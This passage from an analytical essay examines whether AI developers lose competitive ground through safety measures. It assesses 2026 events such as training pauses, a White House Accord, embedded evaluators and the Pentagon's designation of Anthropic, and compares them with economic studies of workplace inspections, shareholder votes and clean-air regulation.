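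Let $Z$ be the amount of safety work that the Accord requires of a signer and that the signer was not yet doing in September. The effect of safety effort $S$ on the lead $L$ is then

$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,L)}{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,S)}.$$

The analyst divides the change in the lead associated with $Z$ by the associated change in safety effort. Suppose a company with no safety team hires 40 people to comply, and a company with a large team hires nobody. Over the following year, the first gains 12 ECI points and the second gains 14. The estimated effect is $-2/40$, or a loss of one point for every 20 safety staff hired. The calculation excludes safety staff whom a company would have hired anyway, for instance because it was rich.

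The timing is better than with the pauses because the government set one date for everybody. The method's weakness is the connection between $Z$ and the lead. Companies with no safety team differ from companies with a large one in nearly every respect that this comparison should hold fixed, and they were already progressing at different rates. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's best score rose by 9.2 points between July 2025 and August 2026, while the best score of any developer rose by 15.0. If xAI simply keeps falling behind at that rate, it will lose about five more points in the first year of the Accord, and the formula will count that loss as an effect of the safety team.

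An analyst could subtract the earlier trend, but xAI's trend is unstable because its parent company may change how many chips it rents out to Anthropic. With only five developers, the result would depend almost entirely on xAI.

The Accord may also change safety effort too little to matter. Without penalties, a signer could call five new hires a safety team and change nothing else. When an instrument hardly moves safety effort, $\operatorname{Cov}(Z,S)$ is close to zero, and dividing by it turns a small chance difference in the lead into a large estimated effect. Gan's model predicts that the Accord won't slow the race at all, because a developer still gains as much from speeding up as before. This prediction doesn't settle whether the extra safety work would make a particular signer lose its place, because every developer in the model has the same fixed safety effort.

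Of the seven events considered here, the Accord still seems the most useful to prepare for. Its dates are known, the signers' unequal starting points are on record, and auditors will be collecting information anyway. An analyst who wrote down a prediction for each signer before December 31 would at least avoid choosing the comparison after seeing the results.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

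In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluator METR access to its systems similar to an employee's. OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations in mid-November. Because the two companies started at different times, OpenAI could in principle be the comparison for Anthropic during the first month, and developers without embedded evaluators could be the comparison for both after that.

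A month is much too short for either company to plan, train and release a new model, so nothing the evaluators changed about its work would have shown up in the ECI. The companies also chose when to begin. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay, and in the sequel he says that Anthropic committed to them "voluntarily and unilaterally". A company that volunteers for embedded evaluators is probably expanding its safety work in other ways, as Anthropic was with its delay and its transfer of staff.

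Evaluators may not change safety effort much, either, since their job is to observe it. People often behave better when watched, and a critical report could lead a company to add safeguards, but that would take time. Evaluators may be more useful for measuring the effects of other events than as a natural experiment themselves.

### OpenAI's lost safety staff

Losing safety staff, by contrast, should reduce safety effort. In May 2024 the leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI resigned, and the team broke up. Siddiqui mentions further resignations in the summer of 2026. That October the company dismissed three safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust, but the three dispute this account. If safety effort slows a developer down, OpenAI should have sped up after losing these people.

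There is only one OpenAI, and no other developer was much like it in 2024. *Synthetic control* is a method for such cases. The analyst builds an artificial comparison from a weighted average of other developers:

$$\hat{L}_t = w_1L_{1t} + w_2L_{2t} + \dots, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

The weights $w_j$ are chosen to make $\hat{L}_t$ follow OpenAI's lead as closely as possible before the event. For instance, a mix of 60 percent Anthropic and 40 percent Google might match OpenAI's past lead quite well even if neither company did so alone. The estimated effect is the gap between OpenAI's actual lead and $\hat{L}_t$ after the event.

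The method fails here at the first step because no weighted average of rivals' scores can match OpenAI's. From March 2023 until early 2024, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4, which scored 126.2. The highest-scoring rival model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored 121.1. The analyst could match on monthly gains instead of levels, but most developers released only one or two important models in that period, which leaves almost nothing to match.

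The result of a simpler comparison with OpenAI's best rival depends on the date. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Date | OpenAI's best model | Best rival | Difference | Change since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2024 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.2 | +1.6 | – |
| December 17, 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | +7.5 | +5.9 |
| March 31, 2025 | o1, 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | −2.0 | −3.6 |

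OpenAI's lead is weak evidence about the effect of losing its safety team. The loss would seem to have added about six points to the lead by December 2024, but three and a half months later it would seem to have reduced the lead by almost four. OpenAI's jump in 2024 came from o1, one of the first reasoning models, which it had surely started work on before it lost the team in May. Its rivals then built reasoning models too.

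The departures don't meet the other conditions either. Leike's complaint about a shortage of computing power suggests that OpenAI's safety effort had fallen before the resignations. A decision to put products first could both drive safety researchers away and speed up releases. Leike then joined Anthropic, so his departure also moved talent from OpenAI to a rival that any comparison should include.

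### The Pentagon and Anthropic's customers

Some events provide evidence about one step in the argument without changing safety effort. After Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model in early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation raised the commercial cost of a position Anthropic already held, so it could help show how customers respond when a developer's stance on safety starts to disadvantage them.

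Customers provide a better comparison group than developers because there are thousands of them. An analyst could compare companies that sell to the Pentagon with similar companies that don't. In an invented example, defence suppliers cut their monthly spending on Claude from $30 million to $18 million, while the other companies raise theirs from $30 million to $33 million. The designation would then have cost Anthropic $15 million a month in sales to defence suppliers. The same calculation for spending on OpenAI's models would show how much of this business went to a direct rival.

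Chance may have affected the legal outcome. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, and appeals courts commonly assign judges to cases almost at random. With different judges, Anthropic might have won. Defence suppliers' purchases in the weeks around the ruling are therefore worth studying, although suppliers that expected the result may have changed their purchases earlier.

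The estimate would still measure the effect of a government penalty. A defence company that fears losing its contracts is reacting to something different from a hospital that likes a cautious supplier, so its reaction is weak evidence of how the market in general rewards safety. The publicity may also have brought in customers who admired Anthropic's refusal. They would appear in both groups of buyers, so comparing the groups would not capture their effect. Restricting military use is also different from working to make a model safe.

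### What chip rules can contribute

Changes in export rules shift computing power but leave safety effort mostly unchanged, so they can't directly show what safety effort does. But they can help remove one source of bias.

Leaving resources out of a comparison adds $\gamma\delta$ to the observed slope of lead on safety effort, where $\gamma$ is what one unit of resources adds to the lead and $\delta$ is the slope of resources on safety effort. If an analyst can use a chip rule to estimate $\gamma$ and can also measure $\delta$, they can subtract this bias. The correction covers only the resource that the rule affects, so talent and founding purpose could still distort the result.

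In April 2025, the United States began requiring a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. To find $\gamma$, the analyst uses this rule as an instrument for computing power and divides the capability that Chinese developers lost by the chips they lost. In January 2025, the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, was 3.0 ECI points behind the best American model. A year later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 6.9 points behind.

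The rule probably doesn't account for all of that. The United States acted three months after DeepSeek-R1 had come unusually close to the American models, so the timing of the rule was tied to how well Chinese developers were doing. An unusually small gap also tends to grow again by itself. The United States relaxed the restriction after three months, and no one knows exactly how many chips each developer went without, because some developers smuggled or rented them. This makes the denominator of the division even more uncertain than the numerator.

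### The seven events compared

None of the events meets all four conditions.

| Event | Changes safety effort | Timing unrelated to prospects | Acts only through safety effort | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | No, except perhaps the dates of incidents | No, paused runs free chips for other uses | Weak, since rivals may slow down too |
| Size thresholds | Little at large developers | Partly, but developers choose a model's size | Probably | Too few models near the lines |
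| White House Accord | Perhaps, mainly at xAI | Mostly | Doubtful | Signers that had to change less |
| Embedded evaluators | Unclear | No | Doubtful | One month between Anthropic and OpenAI, then other developers |
| Lost safety staff at OpenAI | Probably | No | No, talent moves as well | No developer matches OpenAI |
| Pentagon's designation | No | Partly | No, it is a penalty | Good among customers |
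| Chip export rules | Hardly | Partly | No, they act through computing power | American developers, on a different path |

Economists often work with events that fall short of a natural experiment in one respect, and they adjust for the problem or estimate how much it could bias the result. Most of the events here fall short in at least two. For the pauses, both the timing and rivals' reactions are likely to make pausing seem to set a developer back less than it does.

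### How large an effect would have to be

Even a perfect natural experiment could fail because the effect is too small to see. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If an 11-day pause sets a developer back by exactly 11 days, it costs

$$14\times\frac{11}{365}\approx 0.4\text{ points}.$$

Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. By the same calculation, a 90-day wait would set a developer back about 3.5 points.

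The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro originally ran from 158.4 to 170.3, a span of about 12 points, or ten months of progress. Epoch AI's September 2026 data narrow it to a range of 159.0 to 164.9. That is still about six points, or 14 times the progress lost in an 11-day pause.

The interval for a single model somewhat overstates the problem, because models are scored on many of the same tests and so share some of the error. A better guide is how much a developer's results vary from one model to the next. Between February 2025 and June 2026, nine Anthropic models became the company's best, one after another. They ranged from 5.6 points below Epoch AI's trend line to 0.5 points above it, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

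A difference-in-differences estimate uses four scores, one before and one after for each of two developers. If each varies independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the estimate has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$. By the usual rule, an effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as that for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With $\sigma=1.9$, this comes to 10.6 points, or nine months of progress. Averaging over $k$ similar pauses helps, and the number needed to detect an effect of $d$ points is

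$$k = \left(\frac{5.6\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

Recent progress may well be faster than the long-run average. The seven models that set records between October 2025 and June 2026 lie close to a line that rises by 18 points a year, and Amodei wrote in the September essay that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. The table therefore includes paces of 18 points a year and 28 points a year, the latter being twice the long-run average. Each cell gives the loss in points, followed by the number of pauses needed to detect it.

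| Pace (ECI points a year) | 11-day pause | Six-week delay | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.4 (636 pauses) | 1.6 (44) | 3.5 (10) |
| 18 | 0.5 (385) | 2.1 (27) | 4.4 (6) |
| 28 | 0.8 (159) | 3.2 (11) | 6.9 (3) |

Researchers will never observe 159 comparable pauses. Even at the fastest pace of progress, they would need 11 delays like Anthropic's or three 90-day waits, each with a suitable comparison developer. The estimates in the bottom row are also optimistic, because scores will probably vary more from model to model when progress is faster.

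The calculation assumes that a pause delays a developer by exactly the pause's length. OpenAI's pause may have delayed it by less, since smaller runs continued, or by more, if many workloads took weeks to restart. A developer that misses its turn on a new cluster of chips could lose much more than 11 days. But at a pace of 14 points a year, the pause would have to set the developer back by nine months for the effect to be visible in a single case.

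Ordinary variation could easily hide the effect. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI's best model was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's. On June 9, Anthropic's was 0.8 points ahead. This 6.5-point swing took less than seven weeks and happened before any of the pauses. It is nearly twice what a developer would lose by waiting 90 days at the long-run pace. Part of the swing came from Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos in the spring.

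Rank is easier to observe, but changes in it are no easier to explain. Since GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 has led the index the longest, for a little over three months. A leader that waited 90 days while its rivals carried on would therefore very likely lose first place, but it would very likely have lost it even without waiting.

Results also arrive late. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January 2027 and will release it to the public only after further training and testing. By the time the model has an ECI score, the company will have made many other decisions that affect that score.

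### What developers would have to publish

Better data would help more than better statistics. At a minimum, each developer would have to publish:

- how many chips it uses each week for capability research, safety research and customers, and which of these uses gave up chips when safety needed more;
- how many people work mainly on safety, and how many move between safety and capability teams;
- the planned and actual dates of every large training run and release, with the plans recorded in advance;
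- the start, end, reason and scope of each pause, including the work that continued;
- monthly scores of its best internal model on a fixed set of tests, whether or not it has released the model;
- revenue by type of customer, so that researchers can see whether safety practices win or lose business.

The planned dates may be the most valuable item, because they record what a company would have done otherwise. Anthropic's announcement that pretraining would start in January instead of November is a rare public example. It shows, without any statistical test, a delay of at least six weeks at one stage of the work. If outsiders also had the planned release date, they could see whether Anthropic later made up some of the time. They would still need the same information from its rivals to tell whether Anthropic lost ground.

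Public scores appear only when a company releases a model, so a few weeks' difference in release dates can look like a difference in ability. Monthly internal scores would solve this problem by showing progress between releases and including models that a company holds back. Even then, to detect a six-week delay from a single case at the long-run pace, the standard deviation of the scores would have to fall from 1.9 points to about 0.3. Detecting an 11-day pause would require less than 0.08, which no existing set of tests is likely to achieve.

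*Perplexity* may come closer. It measures how well a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. A developer can measure it on millions of words, so there is very little random error. OpenAI has published how its perplexity scores changed over time and wants to help establish a common measure of progress, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If every developer reported perplexity on the same text, a delay in pretraining such as Anthropic's might show up as a flat stretch in the developer's curve. Perplexity would be less useful for studying OpenAI's August pause, which affected reinforcement learning. That stage mainly teaches a model to solve problems, and a model can get much better at this without predicting text any better.

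Developers will object that competitors could learn from such figures. Publishing them six months late could avoid most of the damage, since the frontier advances by about seven points in that time. Embedded evaluators could also receive the data immediately, run a preregistered analysis, and publish only the estimated effect and its uncertainty. To compare companies, the same evaluators would need access to several of them. METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

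## What natural experiments in other industries found

Nine developers and a handful of pauses are too few to settle the question for AI. Researchers have studied for decades whether ordinary companies do worse when they take more care of their workers, customers or neighbours. They have compared hundreds of firms, and in one case used more than a million observations of factories. Their early studies had the same problem as the comparison of AI developers, because they compared companies as they were, and other differences between the companies could have explained the results.

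### Responsible companies and safe airlines

Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance--Financial Performance Link*, studied 469 large American companies. A research firm had rated each one in 1990 in eight areas, including employee relations, product quality and the environment. Like the AI safety index, the ratings drew on published documents, news of fines and scandals, and company questionnaires. They combined the ratings into one score and compared it with each company's profits in the year before and the year after.

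Companies with higher responsibility scores were slightly more profitable in both years. The score's correlation with return on assets was 0.13 for 1989 and 0.18 for 1991, and the relationship held after adjusting for size, debt and industry. In 1991, when a typical return on assets was 5.5 percent, a company scoring one standard deviation above average returned about 0.85 percentage points more than a company with an average score.

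Waddock and Graves proposed that profit and responsible conduct increase each other in a "virtuous circle". In their account, profitable companies have spare money, or "slack resources", and spend some of it on being responsible. Responsible conduct also raises profits by improving relations with employees, customers and local governments.

The order of events supports both halves less strongly than it seems to. For example, a drug company with a valuable patent from 1985 to 1995 might make large profits in 1989, give generously to local schools in 1990, and make large profits again in 1991. The donations would come before the later profits without causing them. Waddock and Graves did not control for earlier profits when they predicted those of 1991, so their result may include many such companies. Skilled managers could also produce both high profits and good ratings, and Waddock and Graves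 suggest adjusting for the quality of management in future work. Their data therefore don't fully support their conclusion that companies face no penalty for responsibility.

*Slack‐resources hypothesis*, a later study of 624 listed American companies from 2001 to 2007, gives some support to the spare-resources half. It found that earlier financial performance predicted later responsibility.

Accidents are a more solid measure than ratings. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined whether the profits of 35 large American airlines predicted their safety between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other incidents, particularly among the smaller ones. This fits the idea that companies under financial pressure spend less on safety, which is reverse causation if the question is how safety affects profits. But an airline with poor managers might both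 lose money and maintain its planes badly, and Rose's correlation can't separate that from the effect of financial pressure. It also doesn't show how spending more on safety would change an airline's profits.

Safety may not rise or fall steadily with profit. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later analysis, by a researcher named Madsen, of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, and a 10 percent deviation was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen suspects that managers who are close to a target cut safety spending to reach it, perhaps without realising. If AI developers behave similarly, the risk would be greatest among those a few weeks from first place, and several developers are usually in that position.

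### Random safety inspections

Workplace inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces have more injuries than others. Injuries also tend to fall after a sudden spike, whether or not an inspector comes. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

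*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms of similar size in the same industries and regions. The study counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep more complete logs, which can make an inspection seem to cause injuries. An AI developer that improves its monitoring may likewise appear to have more incidents. Levine (2012) gave the figures for jobs, payroll and sales in testimony to the US House of Representatives.

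| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The first two intervals are the paper's logarithmic figures converted to percentages. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms and 5.6 percent of the others had gone out of business, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

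The phrase "no detectable job loss" is accurate, but inspections may still have reduced sales. The employment estimate is fairly precise and leaves little room for a loss, but the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out an 8 percent drop.

Employers also saved money. The firms' insurance claims for injuries averaged about $25,000 a year, so a 26 percent reduction saves roughly $6,600 a year. Levine estimates that employers and their insurers saved between $98,000 and $197,000 in total over five years, including indirect costs such as lost production. The estimate of indirect costs is rough because it comes from an insurer's survey of executives.

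The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as only moderate. The inspecting agency chose firms at random, but Levine and colleagues didn't have the full list of firms it had chosen. They had to find similar firms to compare themselves, and a few of those may have been firms that the agency had chosen but didn't inspect.

The same team, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, later studied a federal programme with a proper lottery, which they describe in the appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Each year the federal safety agency made one list of the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and another of the next 7,000. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect into software, which picked that many at random.

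Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Random selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent (p = 0.07) and had no significant effect on sales, employment or survival. The business results match those of the earlier study in a sample 16 times as large, though the effect on injuries looked smaller.

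The 3 percent understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces drawn and later visited some that were not drawn. Over five years, the share of workplaces that had been inspected was on average only about 50 percentage points higher among those drawn than among the rest. Dividing 3 percent by 0.5 gives 6 percent per inspection. The published analysis, by Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 9 percent of serious injuries over five years, close to the original result from California.

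### Close shareholder votes

Shareholders of a listed company can propose that it adopt a responsible practice, such as reporting its emissions, and vote on the proposal. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2015) compared companies where such proposals narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. This is another regression discontinuity design, with far more cases near the cutoff than the computing thresholds for AI models provide.

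Flammer found that share prices reacted better when a proposal passed and that the companies' accounting results were better afterwards. Close votes make the price reaction easy to interpret. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, adopting a proposal would add $100 million, and investors consider the vote a toss-up. Before the vote, the share price already includes half the gain. It rises 0.5 percent if the proposal passes and falls 0.5 percent if it fails, so the difference between the two outcomes is the full 1 percent.

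If boards carried out only half of the proposals that passed, and none of those that failed, the difference would shrink to 0.5 percent. An analyst would then have to double that figure to find the value of adopting the practice. The comparison would also be misleading if managers could follow the count and persuade a few large shareholders to change their votes.

A price reaction on the day of the vote reflects what investors expect, so the later accounts matter. More importantly, the result covers only proposals that won about half the vote. A proposal that a company abandon its most profitable product would rarely get that much support. Flammer's study is therefore good evidence that moderate steps towards responsibility can pay, but it doesn't show that expensive ones would.

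### Clean-air rules

The evidence from American clean-air law is less encouraging. Since the 1970s, regulators have assessed every county each year on whether its air meets national limits for each of several pollutants. If a county exceeds the limit for a pollutant, factories there that emit it must follow stricter rules than identical factories in counties that meet the limit. These rules often require particular equipment.

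Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of factories from 1972 to 1993. They followed the same factories as their counties moved in and out of compliance, and used factories that didn't emit the pollutant to remove the effect of local booms and recessions. A county's status also depended partly on luck, because wind carried ozone from the Ohio Valley to the Northeast and brought some factories there under strict rules for pollution that came from elsewhere.

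Their model of a factory applies almost unchanged to an AI developer. A factory with labour $L$ and capital $K$ produces

$$Q = A(\lambda_L L)^{\alpha}(\lambda_K K)^{1-\alpha},$$

where $A$ is its technology, and $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_K$ are the shares of labour and capital that go into the product and not into meeting the rules. Its measured productivity is output divided by all the inputs it pays for:

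$$\frac{Q}{L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}} = A\,\lambda_L^{\alpha}\lambda_K^{1-\alpha}.$$

If 5 percent of both labour and capital go to compliance, measured productivity falls by 5 percent. A developer that moves 5 percent of its researchers and research chips to safety similarly loses 5 percent of its capability research, unless the safety work also improves its models or brings in more resources.

Greenstone and colleagues found that strict rules reduced the productivity of polluting factories by 2.6 percent, with a standard error of 0.6, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.4 to 3.8 percent. They think the true loss was larger, for two reasons they could partly correct for.

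The estimated 2.6 percent loss is based on revenue, and factories can raise prices when their costs rise. Makers of ready-mixed concrete, whose output the census also counted in cubic yards, raised prices by 2.7 percent under strict rules, which hid most of the estimated fall in their output. The estimate also leaves out the worst-hit factories, which closed and dropped out of the sample. Strict rules added 0.4 percentage points to a yearly closure rate of about 3.7 percent. Correcting for both problems raises the loss to 4.8 percent, or about $21 billion a year, equal to 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits. The corrected figure depends on more assumptions, such as that other industries raise prices in a predictable proportion to their costs.

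Individual industries differed widely from the average. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17 percent of their productivity, oil refineries lost almost nothing, and paper mills gained 2.5 percent. The gain at paper mills fits the business scholar Michael Porter's argument that strict rules can push companies to run their operations better, but the result for manufacturing as a whole doesn't.

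### Why the answers differ

The measures differ in what they cost and whom they benefit. A guard on a dangerous saw is cheap and protects a worker whose injury the employer would have to pay for. Air filters for a chemical plant are expensive and mostly protect people outside the company. Suppose a filter costs a factory $1 million a year and prevents $5 million worth of illness a year in a town of 100,000 people. Society gains $4 million a year. If the factory employs 100 of the residents and would have paid for their illnesses, it saves about $5,000, so its net cost is about $995,000.

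A safety measure can be worth having and still put the company that adopts it at a disadvantage. Greenstone and colleagues didn't count the benefits of cleaner air, such as fewer deaths, so their result is not an argument against the law. Shareholder proposals that win half of the votes are a special case, because many of the people who would bear the cost have already decided to accept it.

Some of the disagreement also comes from imprecise estimates. The California study could easily have missed a loss the size of the 2.6 percent loss in manufacturing, because its interval for sales extended more than 8 percent in each direction. The studies also measured different outcomes: sales and jobs in California, share prices and profits in Flammer's study, and productivity in manufacturing. A factory can become less productive without losing sales if its customers accept a higher price.

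### Which AI safety measures resemble each case

The distinction between protecting oneself and protecting outsiders applies to AI better than any of the estimates do. The table sorts some safety measures by the case they most resemble. The last column is a judgement based on that resemblance, since nobody has measured how these measures affect developers' competitive positions.

| Case | Similar AI safety measures | Who mainly benefits | Likely effect on the lead |
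|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace inspections | Secure test environments, protection against theft of a model, training that makes models more reliable | The developer and its customers | Small, possibly positive |
| Close shareholder votes | Whistleblower policies, published safety frameworks, risk reports | Staff and investors who value them, and the public | Small, positive if enough of them care |
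| Clean-air rules | Blocking dangerous chemistry questions, holding back a model, delaying a training run | Mostly outsiders | Negative, by an amount that varies widely |

Secure test environments belong in the top row, as OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows. Better containment might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and shortened OpenAI's two-week pause, much as a guard on a saw prevents both an injury and a stopped production line.

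The safety index mostly rewards measures in the middle row. Even if those measures turned out to help developers, we could infer little about the measures in the bottom row, which are what people usually mean when they say that caution makes a developer lose its lead.

Engineering can make the measures in the bottom row less burdensome, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers, and a strict rule may encourage such work, as Porter would expect. But engineering cannot shorten a 90-day wait, although a developer can use the time for other work.

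A developer would also suffer some of the harm it does to outsiders, through lawsuits, new laws and lost trust. This moves a few measures towards the top of the table. The developer would bear a smaller share of the harm from the worst accidents, because a catastrophe could cause far more damage than the developer could pay for. Outsiders would then bear most of the loss, even if the courts held the developer fully responsible.

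### Limits of the comparison

The sizes of the effects are much harder to transfer to AI. If safety work slowed a developer's research by the 2.6 to 4.8 percent that manufacturers lost, the developer would fall behind by nine to 18 days of progress a year. A loss as large as the organic chemicals makers' would set it back two months a year. A model typically holds first place for seven weeks, which is much longer than the first delay and slightly shorter than the second.

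But none of the three stronger studies measured how quickly companies improve their products. A factory that is 2.6 percent less productive than its rival can stay in business for ten years with the same gap, whereas a laboratory that is 2.6 percent slower falls another nine days behind every year. The laboratory's gap grows faster if better models speed up the research on their successors.

A small disadvantage could also lose an AI developer more business than it would a factory. Concrete is so expensive to transport that a plant mostly competes with its neighbours. They are often under the same rules, which helps the plant raise its prices. An AI model is available almost everywhere on the day of its release, and many customers can switch to a rival's with little effort. So far no developer has lost the whole market this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept growing after rivals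 overtook them.

Governments imposed the rules in California and in the clean-air studies, whereas AI developers have chosen most of their safety measures themselves. A company that can choose tends to pick the measures that slow it down least, or to adopt them when a delay would do it the least harm. Voluntary measures may therefore appear less of a burden than the same measures would be if a government required them. Greenstone and colleagues also measured the effect of a rule that applied to some factories and not to others, which is closer to the position of a developer that acts alone than to a law that binds every developer.

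The number of companies matters most of all. With 818 firms, the interval for sales in California extended about 8.6 percent in each direction. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so for nine equally variable companies it would extend

$$8.6\times\sqrt{\frac{818}{9}}\approx 82\text{ percent}$$

in each direction. Even a perfect lottery among the nine graded developers would miss an effect many times as large as the one that Greenstone and colleagues found.
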